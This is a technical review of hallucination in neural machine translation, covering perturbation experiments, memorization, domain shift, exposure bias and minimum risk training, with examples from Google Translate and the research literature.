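# Hallucination in neural machine translation and early sequence-to-sequence models

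## How neural translation systems write, and what counts as a hallucination

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, trained on sentences paired with human translations, to translate text from one language into another. Networks of the same design can summarize documents. Their output usually reads well, but occasionally fluent output has little or nothing to do with the input text, called the source. Researchers call output a hallucination when it is at least partly fluent but the source does not support its content. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later work usually cites this paper under the name of its first author, Katherine Lee.

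One public example appeared in July 2018, when Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Reddit users had been collecting similar outputs. Google Translate turned repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, into sentences about cubits and the "sons of Gershon", a clan in the Old Testament. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quotes one sentence that puts the clan at 150,000 members. The figure in the Book of Numbers is 7,500, so that sentence, at least, was probably not a verse copied word for word.

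Some users suspected that private messages were leaking. Google's spokesperson, Justin Burr, denied it and told Motherboard that the system had produced nonsense because it was given nonsense, but declined to say whether the training material included religious texts. Alexander Rush, then an assistant professor at Harvard, pointed to Google's switch to neural translation. He said that such a system learns from text that nearly always looks like human language, and that it learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs". Very unfamiliar input can therefore result in a fluent sentence unrelated to it. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, added that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, and that the Bible may make up a good part of it.

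Google confirmed most of this in January 2019. In The Verge's interview *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*, Macduff Hughes said that a model given gibberish typically falls back on whatever is common on the output side of its training data. For languages with few translations on the web, that is often scripture. The prophecies were in English, so the relevant text is the English half of the Maori or Somali sentence pairs. Hughes said that if the data had consisted of legal documents, the output would have been legalese. He was in a position to know the data, but he was describing what "usually" happens and reported no test. Outsiders could not run one either, because the example that Motherboard sent to Google soon stopped working.

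### A language model with a source attached

Google Translate moved to neural translation in November 2016. The neural systems of that period were encoder-decoder models. The network's encoder turns the source into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and its decoder writes the output token by token. A decoder on its own would be a language model, a system that gives each possible next token a probability given the tokens before it. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) therefore describes the whole system as a language model of the target language, conditioned on a representation of the source.

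In symbols, let x be the source and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the output y. The model's log-probability for the whole output is a sum with one term per token:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

If the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden" is translated as "We found him", the first term is the log-probability of "We" given the German, the second is that of "found" given the German and "We", and the third is that of "him" given the German and "We found". The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any model that assigns probabilities to sequences. Every term is conditioned on the source x, but the equation does not determine how much x affects it. If a term is nearly the same for any source, the system is acting at that step as an ordinary language model continuing its own text.

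Cross-attention brings the source into each prediction. Before writing a token, the decoder computes a weight for every source token. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the decoder uses them to form a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, which feeds into the prediction. Real systems do this several times in parallel and in several layers. When the model writes "found", much of the weight should ideally be on "gefunden", but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. A source token may receive almost no weight throughout the translation, and even a sensible average may have little effect on what the decoder writes.

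Older phrase-based statistical systems stored a large table of short phrases and their translations, extracted from parallel text. To translate a sentence, a system repeatedly chose a source phrase, added one of its stored translations to the output and marked the source words as translated, until every source word was marked. A separate language model helped rank the candidates, but it could not add an unrelated sentence because each piece of output had to come from a table entry that matched part of the source. A bad table or an unknown word led to garbled text, usually with recognizable fragments of the source in it.

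Müller and colleagues use this contrast to explain hallucination. They argue that neural models have no explicit mechanism that enforces coverage of the source, so a source far from the training data can in effect lose its influence on the output. Their own comparison on text from unfamiliar subject areas is consistent with this explanation. The statistical system did better on adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the output conveys) and the neural one on fluency (how well it reads), and they judged 35% of the neural translations to be hallucinations, against 4% of the statistical ones. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the missing coverage mechanism causes the difference.

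### Training, search and scoring

Engineers train these models by maximum likelihood. For each pair in the training data, they adjust the network to raise the probability of the human translation, called the reference, given its source. The loss is the negative of the sum above, added up over all pairs. When training the network to predict the fifth token of a reference, engineers give it the four correct tokens that come before, a practice called teacher forcing.

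In use there is no reference translation, so the fifth token has to follow four tokens that the model wrote itself, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspect that it leads models to rely too heavily on the words already written. A system they had trained on medical text translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" as "Do not pass it." The first word or two must have come from somewhere other than the German, but after "Do not", the rest is a passable continuation for a system trained on many medicine leaflets. This one example doesn't show how much harm exposure bias does in practice, which researchers disagree about.

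A trained model supplies probabilities, and a search procedure turns them into a sentence. The search cannot score every possible output, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Wang and Sennrich used, allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Systems usually use beam search instead. At each step, it scores the possible one-token extensions of a few partial outputs, keeps the k extensions with the highest total scores, and discards the rest. With k = 1, it takes the most likely token at every step. Müller and colleagues used k = 10. Beam search can discard a good translation early because its opening is improbable, and it cannot recover that translation later. So when a system hallucinates, the model may have given the hallucination a higher probability than any correct translation, or the search may have missed a better candidate.

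Most of the studies measure quality at least partly with BLEU. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the proportion of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100 (some papers use 0 to 1). BLEU is meant for whole test sets. On a single sentence, one zero among the four proportions makes the whole score zero, so studies of individual sentences use smoothed or modified versions. Because BLEU measures resemblance to one particular human translation, a correct translation in different words can score badly, and a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the output was clumsy, incomplete or invented.

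### Kinds of hallucination

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) introduced the categories that most later work on translation uses. It first separates hallucinations by whether the source was altered. A hallucination under perturbation occurs after a small change to a source that the model had translated acceptably. In the paper's test, one common word is added to the front of the sentence. The result counts as a hallucination if the model's original output had at least a modest overlap with the reference and the new output has almost no overlap with the original output. A natural hallucination occurs on an unaltered source.

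Natural hallucinations come in two forms. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. In one of Raunak and colleagues' examples, a German sentence saying that something can only be detected through more rigorous controls becomes "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in the same vein. The label "natural" refers to the source sentence, and is slightly misleading here because the example comes from a set of models most of which they had trained on deliberately mispaired sentences. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that keeps repeating a phrase. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence that defines aporia as a situation where the underlying rules make compromise impossible. The system translated it as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

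Detachment also has degrees. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a large share of the fluent hallucinations in their data kept something of the source, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that a detached translation bears no relation to it. They call an output fully detached when nothing of the source remains, as when an invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view became praise for friendly staff. They call it strongly detached when a fragment survives, as when a complaint that bus and subway tickets cost too much in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.

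Research on summarization divides hallucinations differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the history of this division, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that nobody can verify from the source. If an article reports that a factory in Leeds closed in March, a summary that has it closing in May contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that 200 people lost their jobs, when the article gives no number, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination even if it is true, because the article doesn't support it.

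Translations can also contain extrinsic additions. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for a translation company, describe an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". In the Dutch translation, the program is North Korea's. The writer may well have meant this, and the rest of the sentence is fine. Vasileva and Sim call such cases "minimally detached" and report that they are very hard to detect, because a couple of plausible words barely change the meaning as measured by an automatic comparison.

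### Why the rates do not compare

Researchers do not fully agree on what these labels cover. Guerreiro and colleagues' 2022 study explicitly excludes translations that are correct except for one wrong name, because it treats the wrong name as a failed attempt to translate part of the source rather than a sign of detachment from it. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which studies translation from Sinhala into English, creates examples by swapping names and distorting numbers and classes them as "strongly detached", the category that Guerreiro and colleagues had set up for the Stockholm hotel. Agarwal and colleagues also counted outputs that are much too short or merely copy the source as hallucinations, while Raunak and colleagues excluded them.

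Sometimes the definition includes a cause. Raunak and colleagues define natural hallucinations as those that occur when the source sentence has not been altered, and then propose, as a hypothesis to test, that mispaired training sentences produce them. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes the connection with noisy data in its description of the category. Anyone who adopts that wording assumes where natural hallucinations come from before examining any.

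Studies that share a definition can still apply it differently. Müller and colleagues and Wang and Sennrich both call a translation a hallucination when a human judge finds it inadequate and at least partly fluent. This criterion is broad, because a fluent translation can be inadequate without containing invented content. Using the same procedure, Müller and colleagues classed 2% of the human reference translations as hallucinations, which gives an idea of how noisy the measure is. Wang and Sennrich's two annotators agreed on adequacy 82% of the time, compared with the 61% expected by chance.

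Automatic rules avoid disagreement between judges, but they depend on thresholds that can miss most hallucinations. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, treat a translation as hallucinated when its modified BLEU score against the reference is below 1%. Earlier work on unfamiliar text used a similar cut-off on a score for overlapping character sequences. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this second cut-off to 1.3 million translations of clean, familiar text, it flagged two. Professional translators identified 294 hallucinations among 3,415 outputs from the same collection, most of them chosen because a detector had flagged them.

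Perturbation tests have the same weakness. Raunak and colleagues compare the model's output after perturbation with its own earlier output. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, require the translation before perturbation to score above 9 on a variant of BLEU and the one after it to score below 3. They also add misspellings and capitalization errors to the perturbations. They point out that this type of test detects collapses in translation quality, and some of these collapses may not involve detachment.

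Hallucinations are rare on ordinary text, so many early studies worked in conditions that make them common. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) lists such conditions, including altered sources, corrupted training data and text from unfamiliar domains. It also lists detectors that researchers had tested only on artificial hallucinations. This is a sensible way to study a rare event, but the resulting rates cannot be used to estimate how often users encounter hallucinations.

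The term "hallucination" has since spread to false statements that chatbots make without any source, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds that it is still used inconsistently. Newer systems have widened its meaning even within translation. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's hallucinations were mostly translations into the wrong language, surplus text and failed attempts to translate. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) reports hallucination rates between 10% and 32% for four small language models before any translation-specific training, while earlier studies of conventional systems on familiar text reported 0.2% to 2%. These ranges would show that language models hallucinate at least five times as often only if both sets of studies counted the same failures. A model that replies in the wrong language, for example, may still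 have interpreted the source correctly.

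## Perturbation experiments: one added word and the role of memorized sentences

Researchers first studied hallucinations systematically by provoking them. In a perturbation test, Agarwal and colleagues inserted one extra token into source sentences that a system had translated acceptably. Ideally the system would still translate the rest of the sentence, with or without the added word, but it often hallucinated instead. *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on their paper, gives the set-up and the figures.

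### Inserting one token

The main system translated German into English and followed the design of GNMT, Google's translation system at the time. It was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence token by token and updates a running summary called its state. The added tokens were the 100 most common in the vocabulary, the 100 least common, 100 chosen at random from those in between, and punctuation marks. They were inserted at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, just before the last token, or at a random place in the middle.

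Agarwal and colleagues scored the results with an adjusted BLEU on a scale of 0 to 1. It counts only single words and word pairs, weighted 1.0 and 0.8, so that sentences with even a few words in common get some credit. They discarded sentences whose original translation scored 0.09 or less against the reference. They counted a hallucination when the output after an insertion scored 0.01 or less against the original translation.

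By this measure, inserting a token could make 73% of the sentences in a standard test set hallucinate when the system took the most likely token at each step, and 48% when it used beam search. A sentence counted if at least one insertion worked, and more than 300 tokens in four positions gave over 1,200 possible insertions per sentence. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a hallucination, about 70% of sentences would still fail at least once. A single stray word may therefore have been harmless nearly always, despite the 73% figure. The count also includes outputs that were far too short or that stayed in German.

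A later experiment gives a better idea of what one insertion does. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, put a random token in front of English sentences drawn from a training corpus of 18 million English-Chinese pairs. From 50,000 sentences they obtained 1,307 hallucinations, fewer than 3 per 100. The rate among eligible sentences must be higher, because they counted only sentences whose original translation was fairly good. Random misspellings produced another 623 hallucinations and random capital letters 270. In one case, a few missing letters led the model to translate a sentence about Republicans Abroad and their convention delegates as a notice about moderators' right to delete comments. The notice reads like website boilerplate, which a model could well have learned whole from its training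 data.

Xu and colleagues used a Transformer, the design that soon replaced recurrent networks in translation. A Transformer has no running state and uses attention within the encoder and decoder as well as between them. Agarwal and colleagues had also tested a very small two-layer Transformer and could make it hallucinate on 15% of sentences, a lower rate than for their recurrent models. Better overall translation does not explain the difference, because the Transformer's BLEU score of 17.5 was slightly below those of the recurrent models. But the models differed in both size and design, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

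The studies agree more on where to put the extra token than on which token to use. Raunak and colleagues read the 2018 results as showing that the first position is the most reliable, although the online notes are inconsistent about this. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a similar test on 200 well-translated Romanian sentences, in which insertions did less damage the closer they were to the end. The same insertions did much less damage to an Estonian-English model. In the Romanian test, a token outside the model's vocabulary did far more harm than the common word "e", whereas in the 2018 study common tokens were the most reliable trigger. The Romanian test tried only one common word, so it may have missed the harmful ones.

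### Remedies and the unstable decoder

Agarwal and colleagues tried to make their recurrent model more robust with standard precautions against overfitting, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and penalties on large weights. Data augmentation helped most. They added a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. The resulting model was more robust to the kinds of inserted token and the positions it had seen in training than to others, so at least part of what it had learned was specific to those insertions.

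Agarwal and colleagues also suspected that the decoder was unstable. A recurrent decoder computes each state from the previous one, and in a chaotic system a tiny difference can grow at every step until the states no longer resemble the original ones. This would fit the way one extra token can change an entire sentence, and the paper reports signs of hallucination in measurements of the decoder's stability. To test the idea, they rebuilt the network from components that cannot behave chaotically, and it hallucinated significantly more. This result counts against the simplest version of the idea, although the new components may have changed the model in other ways too. Raunak and colleagues later described the attempts to develop a remedy based on decoder instability as inconclusive.

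### Which sentences break

Raunak and colleagues proposed that a model is most likely to hallucinate when the perturbed sentence is one it has memorized. They kept the thresholds of the 2018 test but inserted words only at the start of the source sentence. For each sentence, they tried 30 words sampled from the 100 most common in the training corpus.

They measured memorization by leaving sentences out of training. If M is a score for how closely a model's output matches the reference, the memorization value of a sentence pair i is

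mem(i) = average M of the models trained with i − average M of the models trained without i

A sentence that any competent model can translate has a value near zero, because training on it makes little difference. A high value means that models produce the reference translation only if they have trained on it. Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers, each on about 101,000 pairs drawn at random from a German-English corpus of 160,000, so six models trained on a typical pair and four did not. They kept only pairs that at least two models had not trained on.

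One of the most memorized pairs has a value of 0.82. Its German source begins with the label "frau:" (woman), which the English reference, "they insisted that i was lying", omits. A value of 0.82 would result if models trained on the pair scored 0.95 on average and the others 0.13. Another highly memorized pair, with a value of 0.94, translates "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Nobody could work out either reference from the rules of German and English. By contrast, "they have the same brain, and the same eeg", a word-for-word translation, has a value of 0.

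Raunak and colleagues then perturbed the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 others chosen at random. They repeated the comparison with three versions of M: BLEU, chrF (which measures the overlap of character sequences), and whether the output matches the reference exactly.

| Score used for memorization | Memorized sentences that hallucinated | Random sentences that hallucinated | Hallucinations in all, memorized | Hallucinations in all, random |
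|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

With 30 words and 100 sentences, there were at most 3,000 insertions per set. In the chrF comparison, at least 14% of insertions caused a hallucination in the memorized set, against about 0.03% in the random set. Using BLEU, Raunak and colleagues also raised the minimum memorization value in steps from 0 to 0.9, and the number of hallucinations kept rising. When they restricted the comparison to sentences left out of the training data of at least four models, which makes the memorization estimates more reliable, no insertion into a random sentence caused a hallucination.

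The exact-match version of M is closest to what people ordinarily mean by memorizing a sentence, but its result is much weaker, and a difference between 8 and 4 sentences could easily be chance. Raunak and colleagues attribute the drop to the coarseness of the measure. An exact match is all or nothing, so with ten models only a few values are possible and many sentences must tie. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the strong result depends on a graded measure of memorization, in which a model scores highly for reproducing most of a reference.

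### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorization can be necessary for good performance. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases that together make up a substantial share of the whole. A learner may see a certain kind of rare case only once, and it needs to memorize that example to handle similar ones later. However, *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization in machine learning, describes mislabelled examples and representatives of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable at training time, so a network that fits the rare examples will also fit some of the mislabelled ones.

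Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, supported the theory with image classifiers. They developed the estimator that Raunak and colleagues adapted, and found that memorized training images improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Nobody had shown the same for translation when Raunak and colleagues applied the theory to it in 2021. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, point out that Raunak and colleagues assumed the theory without testing it.

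The theory gives a reason why a translation model would memorize "frau:" and the sentence that follows, and would keep doing so with a larger corpus, since any corpus has rare words and phrases. It doesn't cover the separate claim that a memorized sentence should break when someone puts "and" in front of it. That claim rests on the comparison in the table.

### Cause or correlation

Xu and colleagues cite the 2021 study as showing that memorized training samples cause hallucinations under perturbation. But the study compares two separate groups of sentences, which differ in more than memorization. The memorized examples that Raunak and colleagues print include arithmetic, chants and speaker labels. Such sentences might be fragile because they are odd, whether or not the model has trained on them.

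The test also slightly favours the hypothesis. A sentence can count as a hallucination only if its original translation resembles the reference. A high memorization value nearly guarantees this for a model that has seen the pair, while a random sentence may fall below the 0.09 threshold and be excluded. One printed example with a low value pairs the German for "we had no idea where he was" with an English sentence about a technological problem. A correct translation of the German would fail this check. But the threshold is low, and pairs this bad would have to be very common to explain a gap of 51 to 1.

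The result may also not hold at larger scale. Each model had 42 million parameters for about 101,000 training pairs, or roughly 400 parameters per pair, which leaves plenty of room for memorization. Raunak and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger corpora because those have long tails too. Long tails make memorization likely in larger systems, but a system trained on more data might be less affected by an added word.

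A cleaner test would be to check whether the same sentences are fragile in models that have never seen them. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) come close in *Memorisation Cartography*. For each of five language pairs with English as the source, they trained 40 Transformers, each on a random half of the one million sentence pairs. Their memorization score is the same difference, but calculated from the probability of the reference instead of the similarity of the output. Scores from the first 20 models and the last 20 correlated at 0.94, so the measure is stable.

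The memorized pairs were unusual. They tended to contain rare words, to be longer than average and to have more words that the system had to split into pieces. Dankers and colleagues then ran the insertion test with English-Dutch models. In models trained on these sentences, the sentences that led to hallucinations tended to have higher memorization scores. In models trained on other data, the association disappeared. If the sentences were fragile only because they were unusual, the association should have remained. This is the best evidence that training on a sentence helps make it fragile, but it comes from one language pair, and the two groups of models also differed in the rest of their training data.

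Dankers and colleagues found that leaving memorized sentences out of the training data generally increases hallucination. They removed groups of examples with similar scores, trained new models without them and tested each on 1,000 sentences. Hallucinations generally increased most when the removed group had high memorization scores. In a second experiment, they selected training sentences from a pool of 30 million by their predicted scores. Training on sentences from the region that had proved most useful reduced the tendency to hallucinate compared with training on a random selection. This is what Feldman's theory would predict for translation, since memorized sentences help a model translate other sentences, even though the model's translations of the memorized sentences are more likely to fail when those sentences are perturbed.

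The comparison of memorized and random sentences explains some of the results of perturbation tests. It bears only indirectly on the hallucinations that users encounter, because users rarely enter a sentence from the training data with one word added.

### Memorization in larger systems

Estimating memorization values for a system of realistic size takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, use a definition that needs only one. They call a training pair extractively memorized if the model produces the exact reference when given no more than the first 75% of the source, since it cannot have translated words it was not given.

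They applied this to a large Transformer trained on 48.2 million English-German pairs and found 520 memorized pairs in a sample of 208,242, or 0.25%. The rate was 0.17% for pairs occurring once in the training data and 0.32% for those occurring twice. More repetition did not always raise the rate. In a Russian-English model, it rose from 0.53% for pairs occurring once to 1.20% for those occurring twice, then fell to 0.41% for three occurrences and lower still for four.

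One memorized source is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", whose reference in the training data translates only the question. When Raunak and Menezes changed the ending to "University Courses" or "Summer Courses", the model still gave the same German question and left out the courses. When they changed the beginning, the model translated the whole sentence. Across the sample, the model still produced the memorized output in 52% of cases after they replaced one word near the end, compared with 17% for a word near the beginning and 8% for the first word.

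Commercial systems had the same weakness. In October 2022, Google Translate translated "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and CEOs" into German as if it ended in "ladies and gentlemen". Microsoft's Bing Translator turned "our team is happy to be educated" into the stock phrase for being at the customer's disposal. Raunak and Menezes had found the original sentences with their own model and changed the endings by hand, so these examples show only that such errors exist. They are also milder than most hallucinations in the insertion tests, because the translations keep much of the source.

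Adding a symbol before a memorized sentence can also improve its translation. When Raunak and Menezes added an exclamation mark at the start, the best of the five symbols they tried, the model gave a new translation for 339 of the 520 sentences. The new translations scored 84 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 55 for the old ones. For example, the model had memorized a German translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" that left out Italy, and the new translation included it. In the 2021 experiment, a similar change to memorized sentences caused hallucinations.

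Raunak and Menezes suggest that the opening of a sentence triggers the memorized output. If so, changing the opening would remove the trigger in both experiments, and the model would have to translate the sentence without relying on memorization. A model trained on 48 million pairs can usually do so, whereas one trained on 160,000 may have little ability to do so. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also selected different kinds of sentence. The 2021 examples are oddities, while the search for extractive memorization mostly finds formulaic sentences with poor translations.

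Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared memorization with hallucination on unaltered sentences. They studied distillation, a common way of making small, fast systems. A large model, the teacher, translates the training sources, and a smaller one, the student, trains on those translations instead of the human references. The baseline was a model of the student's size trained on the original references. Averaged over five language directions, the students' rate of extractive memorization was 57% higher than the baselines', although the students had seen only the 18% of the original references that their teachers reproduced. The students' rate of oscillatory hallucination was 31% higher, with large variation and no increase from Polish into English.

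This is weaker evidence of a link between memorization and hallucination than it first appears, because the teachers memorized more than either of the smaller models but produced the fewest oscillatory hallucinations. They did produce the most detached hallucinations, which Dankers and Raunak estimated by counting source sentences whose translation recurred at least five times in the model's output. Any link on unaltered text may therefore hold only for detached hallucinations.

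An attempted remedy also affected memorization and hallucination differently. Dankers and Raunak briefly retrained the teachers on 500,000 pairs whose references they already reproduced almost word for word and with high confidence. Students of these teachers had 59% fewer oscillatory hallucinations. Their extractive memorization fell by 24% on average, but this drop is uncertain because results varied so much between languages. Retraining on random pairs somewhat reduced the teachers' memorization but not their oscillatory hallucinations.

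## Tests on unfamiliar text: domain shift and exposure bias

Outside such experiments, a system often has to translate text that differs in subject or style from its training data, a mismatch called domain shift. Koehn and Knowles (2017) listed it first in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They define a domain as a corpus from one source, which may differ from other corpora in topic, genre, style or formality. They trained one neural and one phrase-based statistical German-English system on each of five corpora (law, medical documents, IT texts, translations of the Koran, and film subtitles) and tested every system on all five domains.

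Each neural system scored about as well as its statistical counterpart on the domain it was trained on, but nearly always scored worse on the other domains. The neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on legal text, compared with 10.2 for the statistical one.

One subtitle in the test data, "Schaue um dich herum", means "Look around you". The neural system trained on IT texts translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran as "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is no more useful but is obviously a failed translation. Koehn and Knowles worried that the neural systems' fluent mistranslations would mislead people who only want the gist of a text. A neural system trained on all five corpora translated the sentence correctly.

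A system can also fail this way because it has seen too little text of any kind. When Koehn and Knowles trained an English-Spanish system on about 377,000 words, a thousandth of their data, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as Spanish text about a coordinating body and self-determination. A system trained on 32 times as much data translated the headline correctly.

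### One model on familiar and unfamiliar text

Koehn and Knowles gave examples of hallucinations but did not count them. Müller and colleagues counted them, using the same five domains and a Transformer trained on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs. The paper's main author judged 100 random sentence pairs per domain without knowing which system produced each translation. The sample also included human references, presented as another system's output. He rated adequacy while looking at the source and fluency from the translation alone.

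The neural system's 35% hallucination rate is its average across the four unfamiliar domains, compared with 2% on medical text. The statistical system's rate rose only from 1% to 4%. The neural system translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", with a reference to section 5.2.

This comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the text. Müller and colleagues also checked whether the other domains were harder to translate. A neural system trained on all the domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on these four test sets, compared with 11.7 for the medical system, so most of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test domains. The Koran and subtitles were difficult even for the system trained on all the domains, which scored 15.9 and 18.5 on them.

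Unknown words explain only part of the problem. About 20% of the words in the IT test set did not occur in the medical training data, compared with 19% for the Koran and 18% for subtitles. Yet the medical system scored 17.1 BLEU on IT but only 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles. Style may matter more than vocabulary, although the study did not measure this.

A single annotator is a weak basis for a percentage, but two later studies with different annotators and nearly the same set-up found similar rates. Wang and Sennrich found 33% to 35%, depending on a detail of training. Wang, Liu and Lam (2023) found 39% in *Progressive Translation*. They also trained a model on 180,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, less than a third as many as in their medical data, and it hallucinated on only 11% of unfamiliar text. TED talks cover many subjects in ordinary language, which probably helped. However,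 the TED model's test set was also different, with no text from the Koran or subtitles.

Müller and colleagues tried several remedies, and reconstruction reduced hallucinations most. It adds a second training task, in which the model must recover the German source sentence from its own English translation. If the translation contains nothing of the source, the German is hard to recover and the loss is high. Reconstruction lowered the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text from 35% to 29%. If each figure is based on 400 translations, this difference could be due to chance.

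Another remedy is to train a second model on the first one's translations. This raised BLEU on unfamiliar text from 11.7 to 13.1, compared with 12.5 for reconstruction, but lowered hallucinations only to 33%. BLEU is therefore a poor guide to whether a remedy reduces hallucination.

Some of the hallucinations begin partway through a sentence. In one source sentence, Turkish production amounts to 1.3% of Chinese production. The medical system produced "1.3% of a Chinese" and continued with "hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a type of cell that drug makers use to produce proteins. "Chinese" is a correct translation, but in medical text "hamster" is a likely next word. After reconstruction training, the translation no longer mentioned a hamster.

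### Minimum risk training

The hamster is the kind of output we would expect from a decoder that relies too heavily on the tokens it has already generated. Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias causes this overreliance, because a model trained only on correct preceding tokens is never trained to return to the source after making a mistake.

To test this, they needed a form of training in which the model works from its own output. They chose minimum risk training, which *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) had adapted from statistical systems. For a source x with reference y, the model first generates a small set S of candidate translations. The training then minimizes the expected loss, or risk:

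risk(x, y) = Σ Q(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y), summed over the candidates ỹ in S

Δ measures how bad a candidate is. Wang and Sennrich used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, so a perfect match with the reference has a loss of 0 and an unrelated sentence a loss near 1. Q is the weight of each candidate, calculated from the model's own probabilities P:

Q(ỹ | x) = P(ỹ | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, where the sum runs over all candidates y′ in S

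The exponent α controls how much the weights depend on those probabilities. Wang and Sennrich set it to 0.005, so a candidate a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight.

Suppose four candidates have losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 and nearly equal weights, so the risk is about 0.75. The model can lower the risk by making the first two more probable and the last two less probable. In general, differentiating the risk shows that training raises a candidate's probability if its loss is below the current risk and lowers it if its loss is above. Maximum likelihood training, by contrast, never scores a complete translation that the model generated.

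Wang and Sennrich trained Transformers on medical text by maximum likelihood, then continued with minimum risk training on the same text, using four random candidates per sentence. On the four unfamiliar domains, the hallucination rate fell from 33% to 26% in models trained with label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from putting nearly all its probability on one token. In models trained without it, the rate fell from 35% to 29%. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 translations judged per system. BLEU rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points on unfamiliar text and hardly changed on medical text.

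Some translations stopped counting as hallucinations after minimum risk training but were still wrong. A German sentence telling the reader not to listen to the deniers came out as "Do not drive or use machines" before the training and as "Do not apply to dleugner" afterwards. The second version no longer counted as a hallucination because the annotator found it less fluent. Wang and Sennrich prefer it because it at least includes an attempt to translate the word for "deniers". A reader would also notice the error.

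### Why an early mistake goes unpunished

To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich then took two sentences for each source sentence: the reference and a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They fed both through the decoder, recorded the probability the model gave each token, and averaged these probabilities at each position over many sentences.

A model that relied heavily on the source should assign the distractor low probability throughout. The model trained by maximum likelihood gave the reference clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the tokens of both sentences about the same probability.

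A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an early advantage carries forward. Suppose each of the first two tokens of a correct translation is five times as probable as its counterpart in an unrelated sentence. The correct translation is then 25 times as probable. If the source influenced every later token, this ratio would keep growing. If the later tokens are equally probable in both sentences, the unrelated sentence is penalized only for its first two tokens, and the ratio stays at 25 however long the sentences are. If the unrelated sentence is a stock medical phrase whose later tokens each have a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the correct translation, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.25 per token, and the unrelated sentence becomes the more probable one after 15 later tokens.

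On medical sources, Wang and Sennrich found a similar pattern at the later positions, but the model gave the first tokens of the reference much higher probabilities than the first tokens of the distractor. Decoding therefore rarely continues an unrelated sentence to the later positions, where the pattern would favour it. This would explain why the model seldom hallucinates on familiar text despite having the same weakness there.

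After minimum risk training, the model was more certain at later positions, with a larger increase for references than for distractors. The probability of an unrelated sentence therefore now fell slightly relative to that of the reference at each step.

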